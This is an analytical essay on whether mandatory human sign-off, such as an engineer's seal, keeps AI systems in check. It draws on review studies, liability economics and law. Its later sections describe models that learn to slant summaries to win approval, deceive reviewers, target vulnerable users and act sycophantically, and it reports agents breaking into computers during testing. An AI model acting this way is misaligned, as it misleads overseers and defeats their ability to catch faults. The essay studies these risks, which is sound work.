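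In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system's advice about as often as a fair one's. This kind of fault is hard to see because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only across many applicants.

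People sometimes catch an algorithm's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to score reports of child neglect by risk, and call staff decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a period when a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. Staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

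Judges also did better than an algorithm in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). In some cases but not others, the judge saw a software assessment of the risk that the defendant would miss court or reoffend. Seeing it did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but letting the software decide alone would have made them worse.

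The Allegheny staff had information that the software lacked, such as what the caller had said. Similarly, an engineer who has visited the footbridge site and spoken to the client might notice that the design ignores a school entrance. An engineer who receives only the AI system's drawings and summary of the options has to find the system's mistakes in material it prepared.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

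Most experiments last an hour or two. The best evidence of what happens to reviewers over months comes from software companies, where colleagues normally review a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. Company policy rather than law requires this review, and the reviewer does not risk losing a licence. But software firms, unlike most engineering firms, record every approval and comment.

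*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked them to double their output with AI within a year, and they had roughly done so by April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

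The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. About half continued to get a human's approval without comment. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed pull requests, because the total number of pull requests was growing too. If the figures cover the same period, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds. Reviewers were therefore reviewing more than before, but not enough to keep up with the growing total.

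Despite this, the usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a feature there. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have had to undo more of the unread code if it had been full of obvious faults.

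But a steady merge rate means little once the company has made its reviews more lenient, as He and colleagues point out. Changes are reversed only after somebody notices a problem, so the reversal rate leaves out undiscovered security holes and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Staff may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. The figures are therefore consistent both with automated reviewers doing the job well and with faults accumulating unnoticed. Engineers would find them even less reassuring, because a completed footbridge can't be undone the way a code change can.

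There were also signs that reviewers paid closer attention to AI's work. Compared with the same developer's other pull requests from the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers who engage with AI-written code may therefore scrutinise it at least as closely as a colleague's. These figures exclude code that nobody reviewed.

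Studies of open-source projects have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI system without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most. The review rate for "fleet operators", whose work shows the heaviest automation, fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

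*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no sign that using AI for code review removes the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. Automated review might still free people to concentrate on the difficult changes. The survey measured only correlations, and interviews suggested that teams may turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded.

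### What happens to an engineer's hours

Suppose an engineer has 1,800 hours a year for review and a proper check of a footbridge design takes 40 hours. She can check 45 designs a year. If AI systems produce 450 a year, checking them all properly takes 18,000 hours. Her firm can hire nine more engineers, or she can spend four hours on each design.

She could also check 45 designs properly and seal the rest unread. If nine of the 450 had a serious fault and she picked her 45 at random, she would find about one of the nine on average. She would be likely to find more by choosing the riskiest designs, but only if she could recognise them without a full check. The law on plan stamping also makes no exception for designs that look safe.

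Software can reduce the 40 hours. If a conventional code checker handled the routine calculations and left her ten hours of work per design, the 450 designs would need two and a half engineers. This is probably the most realistic way to keep the review genuine, if the firm spends the saved time checking what the software cannot, such as whether the client saw all the reasonable options.

A firm could also hire ten engineers. If AI makes designs very cheap, clients could pay for 40 hours of review and still spend less than before. The software company in He's study could also have hired more reviewers, but it increased their number by half when keeping the load constant would have required tripling it. It left most of the remaining work to automated review.

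### Rules that try to compel a real review

Some laws set requirements for the review itself. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

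These provisions mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. An engineer with a clear display, good training and a stop button would satisfy much of Article 14 even if her employer gave her 72 seconds per design. Knowing about automation bias may not help much, since the doctors in Pakistan had been trained to use AI and still followed some of the planted errors.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But if they see the same blurred image and confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check will catch fewer of them. The Act also lets EU or national law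 drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. These are some of the most likely uses of the technology. The duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply, so there is no record of how well they work.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, addresses the kind of practice ProPublica described at Cigna. Health insurers may use AI to assess claims, but software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Regulators can inspect the software, which must not base its assessment solely on data about groups of patients.

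A doctor who rejected claims in batches without opening the files would plainly not meet this standard. It is less clear whether a doctor would meet it by opening each file, reading the AI system's summary and agreeing 30 seconds later. The statute sets no minimum review time, and a fixed minimum would be a crude test, because some claims are simple and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else. No published study appears to have measured whether California's insurers now deny fewer claims or whether their doctors spend longer reviewing them.

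Green suggests instead that an agency should have to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and win public approval for the plan, before it can use an algorithm. A licensing board could require similar evidence from an engineering firm. It would plant known faults in some of the designs sent for sealing and count how many the engineers found. The firm would need to remove the faulty designs before anyone built from them, and engineers who expected a test might be more careful than usual. Even so, the board would learn how many faults its licence holders catch, which neither Article 14 nor SB 1120 requires anyone to measure.

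## When liability makes a signatory check

Lawmakers can also let the signatory decide how much to review and make them pay if a fault gets through. An engineer who could lose her house over a bad footbridge has a reason to check the drawings even if nobody monitors her review. The strength of that reason depends on how likely she is to be caught and how much she has to lose.

### Why the law makes a third party answer

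In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people, such as a fraudulent company's accountants and lawyers, liable for wrongs they did not commit but could have prevented. He called this gatekeeper liability when they could have disrupted the wrong by refusing to cooperate. For example, an auditor can refuse to certify a company's accounts, and an engineer can refuse to seal a drawing.

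Kraakman set four conditions for this kind of liability to succeed. The misconduct must be serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Gatekeepers must not already have enough reason of their own to prevent it. They must be able to prevent it reliably, even when the wrongdoer objects or could go to someone else. Legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

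Penalties can deter an AI system's owner, but the system itself has no money for a court to take, and nobody can imprison it. That strengthens the case for gatekeepers, but it is more doubtful that they could reliably stop a bad design. Kraakman wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), that gatekeeping against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can get around the honest gatekeepers. A client in Florida whose engineer refuses to seal a design can try tens of thousands of other licence holders.

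*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists other well-known weaknesses. Gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing, so an engineer might respond to the threat of a lawsuit by adding disclaimers to her drawings. Gatekeepers also depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor.

### Signatories who cannot pay

A person is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay in full what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care to avoid accidents, and care increases with wealth. Large firms have the same problem. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars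 in damage, because it can lose only its $100 million.

The effect is weaker if people are liable only for negligence, as professionals usually are. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, so taking care only makes a payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, someone who takes proper care pays nothing. Shavell found that people therefore start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth than under strict liability. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) points out that Shavell's analysis treats care as effort rather than spending, which affects the comparison.

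### When checking pays

A simple model shows when a signatory gains by checking. It uses six quantities:

- q is the chance that the work has a serious fault.
- d is the chance that somebody traces a fault to the signatory and makes them pay.
- r is the share of faults that a check catches.
- L is the loss that a fault causes.
- A is the signatory's assets at risk, meaning whatever they could lose, including a licence or their liberty, expressed in money.
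- c is the cost of checking.

Checking saves the signatory money only when it catches a fault that somebody would otherwise have traced to them. They then avoid losing L or A, whichever is smaller. Checking therefore pays if

r × q × d × min(L, A) > c.

Suppose a proper check of the footbridge takes 40 hours at $150 an hour, so c is $6,000. The check catches 80% of faults, 2% of designs have a fault, half of all faults get traced, and each fault causes a loss of $5 million. An engineer with $500,000 at risk gains 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000, or $4,000, from a check that costs $6,000, so she does better by not checking. An engineer with $5 million at risk gains $40,000 and checks. The check is worth its cost to an engineer with more than $750,000 at risk.

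If AI improved until only 0.2% of designs had a serious fault, the engineer with $5 million would gain only $4,000 from checking, so she would stop too. More wealth would not change her decision, because she can never owe more than the $5 million loss. Yet the check would still prevent an average loss of $8,000 across everyone affected, more than it costs. She ignores half of that benefit because she expects to be held liable for only half of all faults. If AI improved further and fewer than 0.15% of designs were faulty, a full check would cost more than it saved, and skipping it would be reasonable on these figures.

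Adding more signatories can also reduce each one's reason to check. Suppose each check catches 80% of the remaining faults. At the original fault rate of 2%, a careful first engineer would leave faults in only 0.4% of designs. A second engineer with $5 million at risk would then gain $8,000 from checking, and a third only $1,600. Tuch notes that the gatekeepers on a major transaction affect one another's behaviour. At the Hyatt Regency, several people could have checked the walkway connections, and each had some reason to think somebody else was responsible for them.

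Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates two problems that earlier writers had treated as one: some defendants are never caught, and others are caught but cannot pay. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Better records would help investigators trace faults, but even if they traced every one, an engineer with $10,000 in assets would gain only $160 from checking.

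Legal rules can also protect a signatory whose identity is known. Under the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, a court refuses to help a claimant who shared in the wrongdoing, so a company that broke the law may be unable to sue the adviser who carelessly approved its conduct. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, want courts to reconsider this and similar doctrines.

### The price of an unchecked signature

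The same figures give the lowest price at which someone would rationally sign without checking. Ignoring the few minutes it takes to sign, that price is their expected loss, q × d × min(L, A).

| Assets at risk | Gain from a $6,000 check | Does checking pay? | Lowest price of a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $80 | No | $100 |
| $500,000 | $4,000 | No | $5,000 |
| $5 million | $40,000 | Yes | $16,000 |

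The last price is $6,000 for the check plus $10,000 for the faults it would miss. A client who only wants a valid signature will therefore prefer the signatory with the least to lose, who is also the least likely to check the work. This is the strongest economic argument for the proxy claim.

The financial risk per signature falls further when someone signs in bulk, because they can lose the same assets only once. Someone with $10,000 who signs 450 designs in a year will almost certainly be caught over at least one, but can lose no more than $10,000 in total, or about $22 per signature.

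### Ways to raise the stakes

A licence puts future income at risk. Suppose the engineer with $500,000 would earn $100,000 a year less without her licence and expects to work for another 15 years. Ignoring interest, she now has $2 million at risk, and checking is worth $16,000 to her. Requiring a licence also prevents the person with $10,000 and no qualifications from signing. Losing a licence is a weaker threat to an engineer one year from retirement, for whom a check would be worth only $4,800. The threat also depends on the board revoking licences. A $1,000 fine, like some in Florida, adds $8 to the value of a check.

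A board can also punish an engineer for failing to supervise, even if the design is sound. Better AI doesn't weaken that deterrent. If a board audited 3% of sealed designs at random, and failing an audit cost an engineer $300,000 in lost work, skipping a check would cost her $9,000 on average, however rare faults became. But the auditors would need evidence of a real review, such as her own calculations, because she could keep a convincing file without reviewing the design.

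Compulsory insurance can make a signatory with few assets take account of the whole loss. Such signatories rarely want to buy it, because much of the premium covers losses that they would never have to pay. For Shavell's person with $30,000, that share would be seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover. If the law made full cover compulsory, a fair premium would be $50,000 for an unchecked footbridge design and $10,000 for a checked one. Even someone with only $10,000 would have to find $16,000 for the check and the premium, so nobody could offer a signature for $100.

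This works only if the insurer can tell who checks. If it cannot, it has to charge everyone the same premium, and nobody saves anything by checking. The engineer with $5 million, who used to check because her own money was at risk, would stop. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance could then make people less careful. Insurers can reduce the problem by making the signatory pay the first part of each claim, but on these figures that part would have to exceed $750,000.

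The law could instead require signatories to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objected that such a rule excludes people who could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. A $750,000 minimum for engineers, for example, would shut out many careful young people. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that insurance requirements can also exclude people with few assets.

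Criminal liability threatens even people who have no money, but prosecutors must prove more than a mistake. Suppose someone would pay $1 million to avoid prison, but only one fault in a hundred would lead to a conviction. The threat would then add $160 to the value of a check. The Americans who lent their identities to overseas workers risked prison for as little as $3,450.

Limiting how many designs an engineer may sign would reduce what she gains by skipping checks. India has a similar limit for auditors. An individual generally may not audit more than 20 companies at a time, not counting some small companies. If an engineer could seal only 45 footbridges a year, she could not use the hours saved by skipping checks to seal more. If those hours were worth only $50 each in other work, a check would cost her $2,000 in lost earnings, and the engineer with $500,000 at risk would find it worthwhile.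 But she might find other work that paid as well as sealing footbridges, and a client could still hire ten engineers who did not check.

### What insurers did about AI in 2025 and 2026

Insurers disagreed about whether to cover AI at all. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injuries and property damage, so engineers usually need separate cover for design errors.

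In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time, so a filing doesn't show that customers have lost their cover.

Other companies began selling insurance specifically for AI. In spring 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays if an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Some professional liability insurers still cover AI under their ordinary policies but ask applicants which tools they use and who reviews the output.

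An exclusion puts an engineer's own assets back at risk, so a wealthy engineer might check more carefully or stop using AI. It hardly affects an engineer with few assets, and it makes anyone injured by the footbridge less likely to receive compensation. Regulators can prevent such exclusions where insurance is compulsory. English solicitors, for example, must buy cover that meets minimum terms, which restrict what insurers may exclude.

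The new policies address a different part of the problem. An insurer can learn from tests roughly how often an AI system makes mistakes, but not whether the engineer read a particular set of drawings. Asking about review on an application form helps little, since few firms will write that nobody reviews the output. Unless insurers inspect review records or test reviewers with planted faults, they are close to the insurer in Shavell's case who cannot observe care.

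### What the model leaves out

Many engineers check designs because they would be ashamed to seal a dangerous one, so the model's prediction that most engineers of moderate wealth never check anything is surely wrong. Its figures are a better guide to whether a change makes engineers more or less likely to check than to what a particular engineer will do.

The model also leaves out repeat business. *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* (Gerner-Beuerle, 2009) explains how reputation is supposed to discipline investment banks. If a bank sells a weak company's shares as a good investment, buyers will demand a discount on the next shares it sells, and companies will pay it lower fees. But reputation only works this way in a competitive market where customers can distinguish careful firms from careless ones. Auditing was not very competitive. After Arthur Andersen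 collapsed in 2002, four firms audited about 80% of public companies in the United States and Europe.

There are far more engineering firms, but clients can rarely see how carefully an engineer checks. A client in a hurry may even prefer an engineer known for asking few questions. Reputation encourages checking most when the people who would suffer from a fault also choose the signatory, but the pedestrians who use a footbridge do not choose its engineer.

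People also misjudge the risks. An engineer who has reviewed 50 sound designs from an AI system may conclude that it very rarely produces faulty ones. But if 2% of its designs were faulty, she would still have a 36% chance of seeing 50 sound ones in a row.

Finally, the model counts only losses that somebody can make the signatory pay for. If an AI system steered the client towards a sound but unnecessarily expensive bridge, the client might never find out, and the engineer would gain almost nothing by looking for the problem.

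### The moral crumple zone

Liability may also fall on someone who had little control over what went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the reputation of the technology rather than the person.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators relied on indirect readings, inferred that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage led to the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the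 reactor.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the aircraft's nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, which made the correct action seem wrong. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

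Elish's third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's automatic braking to be off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was allegedly streaming a television show before the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

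The operators made mistakes in each case, and Elish does not deny it, but she objects that blame concentrated on them when the people who had designed and managed the systems also had control. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while displaying to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the press and the courts focused on the machine and its maker.

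Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, so her cases do not show that courts usually punish the wrong person. But a signatory requirement goes further than press coverage because it settles in advance who will be responsible. Under Missouri's statute, for example, Gillum was responsible for connections that another company had changed.

### Whether an employee can refuse

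One reply is that a signatory, unlike a pilot in a falling aircraft, can refuse. An engineer has days to read the drawings. If the AI system's reasoning is too obscure to check, she can decline to seal the design or charge more for the risk. Either way, the client learns that something is wrong, so liability could be useful even when it doesn't lead to a check.

This reply is convincing when the engineer is independent and has plenty of other clients. An employee who refuses to sign may lose her job, and her employer can give the design to a colleague. The employer also decides how many hours she gets for each review.

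Employers have their own reason to want a proper check, because vicarious liability makes them pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. A firm with $5 million would gain $40,000 by giving the engineer the 40 hours she needs, even if she had only $10,000. Kraakman treats employees' lack of assets as the main argument for vicarious liability. But he also cites research showing that a firm may prefer to monitor less if its monitoring could produce evidence against it. An engineering firm might similarly avoid recording how long its staff spend on each review.

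Employment law gives a refusing employee limited protection. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor named Grace Pierce objected to testing a drug on people because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. Ortho took her off the project and she resigned. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that employers may not dismiss staff for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, which a professional code of ethics can sometimes supply. But it ruled against Pierce because the judges thought she had a medical disagreement with her employer. They also pointed out that the drug trial could not start until the FDA had reviewed it.

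An engineer fired for refusing to seal plans she had not supervised would have a better case than Pierce, because licensing laws plainly forbid plan stamping. Her case would be much weaker if she had supervised the work and refused because she suspected the AI system had slanted the options it gave the client.

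## Whether a required signature confines what an AI system steers

The confinement claim rests on five premises:

1. The consequential things that the system could bring about need a signature.
2. The signatory understands the work.
3. The signatory can refuse to sign, and will refuse if something is wrong.
4. The system does not choose its output for its effect on the signatory.
5. The rule stays in force.

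Each premise can be partly true. An engineer who catches most slanted designs confines the system more than one who catches none.

### Acts that need no signature

A missing signature stops only acts that depend on legal effect. A contractor will not pour concrete in a Los Angeles street without a permit, but a message can persuade its reader, and a program can run, whether or not anyone is legally responsible. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. The law forbids such intrusions and can punish people for them afterwards, but the agents did not need anyone's signature to carry them out.

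The footbridge system could also influence the bridge's design without going through the engineer. It could write to hundreds of residents to build support for one layout, and the letters would not need anyone's professional seal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

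In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the acts that do need approval. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and distinguish inventing methods from adopting them. They argue that institutions, organisations and regulators limit how fast AI is adopted, so its use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what is technically possible. They also expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI systems, which would give accountable humans a large role.

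The example of software supports part of this argument. No law requires a licensed person to approve software, and AI was soon writing most of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied. Bridges and drugs have not changed nearly as fast, and signatory requirements are probably one reason. The first premise is therefore fairly sound for buildings, medicines and large payments, but weak for persuasion and computing.

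### Designs that the signatory cannot follow

Studies of human review show that signatories often miss faults when they have too little time. But even an engineer with plenty of time might be unable to tell why a design produced by a very capable AI system is good.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so the result could vindicate the move. A baffling joint in a bridge might also be brilliant, or it might have a fault that the usual calculations do not cover.

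An engineer who seals only what she understands confines the system well but gives up some of its best designs. She could instead seal the baffling joint because the system's earlier bridges have stood, but then she is trusting its record instead of her own judgment. Her client will probably prefer that she do this whenever it is cheaper. So the premise can hold only if engineers, or the boards that license them, are willing to turn down designs that may be better than anything a person would have drawn.

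### Refusal when the client can ask someone else

In the checking model, an engineer with few assets gains little by looking for faults. Even a careful engineer's refusal has limited effect if the client can go elsewhere. Suppose each engineer who sees a bad design refuses it 90% of the time, and the client keeps asking until somebody signs. If the engineers decide independently, the chance that the first ten all refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the client has about a 65% chance of getting a signature from one of them.

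Real engineers learn from the same textbooks and would tend to refuse the same designs, so the client's chances would usually be lower. But an AI system could raise them again by suggesting engineers who had approved similar work. A licensing board could respond by keeping a register of refusals, so that the second engineer would learn why the first had declined. A drug company has fewer options, because if the FDA puts its trial on hold, it cannot go to a second American regulator.

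Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a sufficiently capable AI system to reach its goals partly through people. It could get money, pay people who did not know whom they were working for, and persuade or deceive others. They do not think anyone can list its methods in advance, just as a weak chess player cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can predict that it will win. On this view, if a law requires a person's signature, the system could try to get it by paying, persuading or deceiving that person.

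AI agents can already post jobs for people, though there is little evidence that they hire many. The argument also assumes that the system has a lasting goal of its own, whereas a design program might have no goal beyond producing the drawing. If a system were of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a signatory requirement would at best delay it and leave records that an investigator could follow.

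### What the system's score rewards

The fourth premise concerns how a developer trains and selects the system. Call the design x, and let m stand for everything that the engineer sees, including the drawings, the calculations, the summary and the list of alternatives. P means "the chance that". If nobody has to sign, a system that aims for a working bridge picks the design with the highest

P(x works).

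If an engineer has to sign, the bridge must get past her first, so the chance of success becomes

P(signed, given x and m) × P(x works).

The signatory requirement has added a second factor, and the system can raise it through m without improving the bridge.

Suppose the system has two footbridge designs. An unusual one has a 98% chance of lasting 20 years without major repairs, and a conventional one has a 90% chance. For either design, the system can write a plain summary that puts the weak points on the first page, or a slanted one that leaves them in an appendix.

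| Design and summary | Engineer signs | Bridge works | Signed and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, plain | 60% | 98% | 58.8% |
| Unusual, slanted | 90% | 98% | 88.2% |
| Conventional, plain | 80% | 90% | 72.0% |
| Conventional, slanted | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

If the developer scores the system on technical merit alone, the unusual design wins with 98%, whichever summary comes with it. The score does not depend on m, so training does not favour the slanted summary.

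Scoring on approval favours the conventional design with the slanted summary, which the engineer signs 95% of the time. That design is less likely to work, and the summary hides its weaknesses.

If the system earns a point for each working bridge built, the unusual design with the slanted summary scores highest, at 88.2%. In this example the client gets the better bridge, because the slant offset the engineer's excessive wariness of an unfamiliar design. But she signed without a fair view of the design's weak points, and the same slanting would work just as well for a design that earned the system points in a way the client disliked.

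If the engineer discovers the slant in more than about 18% of cases and then always refuses to sign, the best slanted option falls below 72%. A system that earns points for working bridges then does best with the plain summary of the conventional design. This supports the confinement claim, since she needs to catch only about one slanted summary in five. However, a small slant, such as a slightly generous description of the soil, would be harder to catch. The system would also still have picked the conventional design partly because she is more likely to sign it.

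Under the first way of scoring, the system stays within the technical task even if no signature is required. The developer's choice of scoring confines it, and licensing boards have no say in that choice. Under the other two ways, the signature gives the engineer a chance to stop a bad design, but it also gives the system something to gain by influencing her.

Scoring on merit alone is difficult because a structural solver cannot determine whether the bridge leads to the right place. If the developer asks people to judge that from the drawings and summary, the merit score becomes an approval score. Commercial pressure can also select for approval, as when a company trains its system only on solver results but keeps selling whichever version gets the most designs sealed.

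### Models trained on human approval

Developers commonly train language models partly on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings, and training makes the language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that are rated highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly. RLHF raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed correctness. Reviewers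 accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% afterwards. Their acceptance of wrong answers about the stories rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the training had rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, and the resulting faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the reviewers' own simple tests too. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which matches the difference between scoring on approval and scoring on merit.

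Later work has weakened the main finding. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off very early. They estimate that in about 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they used a newer model, supplied the full stories and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared.

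Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests on people. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how often ordinary training leads models to do so. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, but it may still show what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot check the one it gives. A system that designs a footbridge from an incomplete soil survey, for an engineer who has never visited the site, could be in a similar position.

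Feedback from users may be riskier than feedback from paid reviewers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A design system with thousands of customers might learn to slant its summaries only for engineers who sign quickly. A board that tested the system with careful engineers would then find nothing wrong. The study's users were simulated, though, and real engineers may give fewer clues about how closely they read.

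*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language more directly. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating. On a set of marketplace tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In their model, training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the chances to add up to one. Agreement becomes more common if the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. When training is weak, this happens if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward.

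Suppose the engineer says a footing is deep enough when it is not, and the model gets one more unit of reward for agreeing with her than for correcting her. With β at 1, a model that would have agreed half the time agrees 73% of the time after training. A model that was confident of the right answer, and would have agreed only 2% of the time, agrees about 5% of the time. A model that knows the right answer therefore still corrects the engineer in most cases, but training makes it more likely to agree with her mistake.

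Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in reward were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also derived a penalty that stops training from making the model agree more, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. They contrast human preferences with rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a proof checker accepts a proof. If a verifiable reward favoured agreement, it would be misspecified, whereas a reward model that learns from people who like agreement reproduces their preference faithfully.

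### Training a system not to plan ahead

Supporters of signatory requirements worry partly about steering that takes several steps. A system might choose an unusual joint in a design because the client would later need years of monitoring by the system's own software. Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage this, because it adjusts how likely each action is according to all the rewards that follow. If the monitoring contract earns a reward, training makes the choice of joint that led to it more likely, even if nobody noticed the connection.

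Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, designed a training method called MONA to prevent this. It adjusts each action using only the reward for that step. To keep the system from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful the step seems likely to be later. The system can learn a long plan, but only one whose steps each make sense to the overseer when proposed. The researchers prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary training gives it one at every step.

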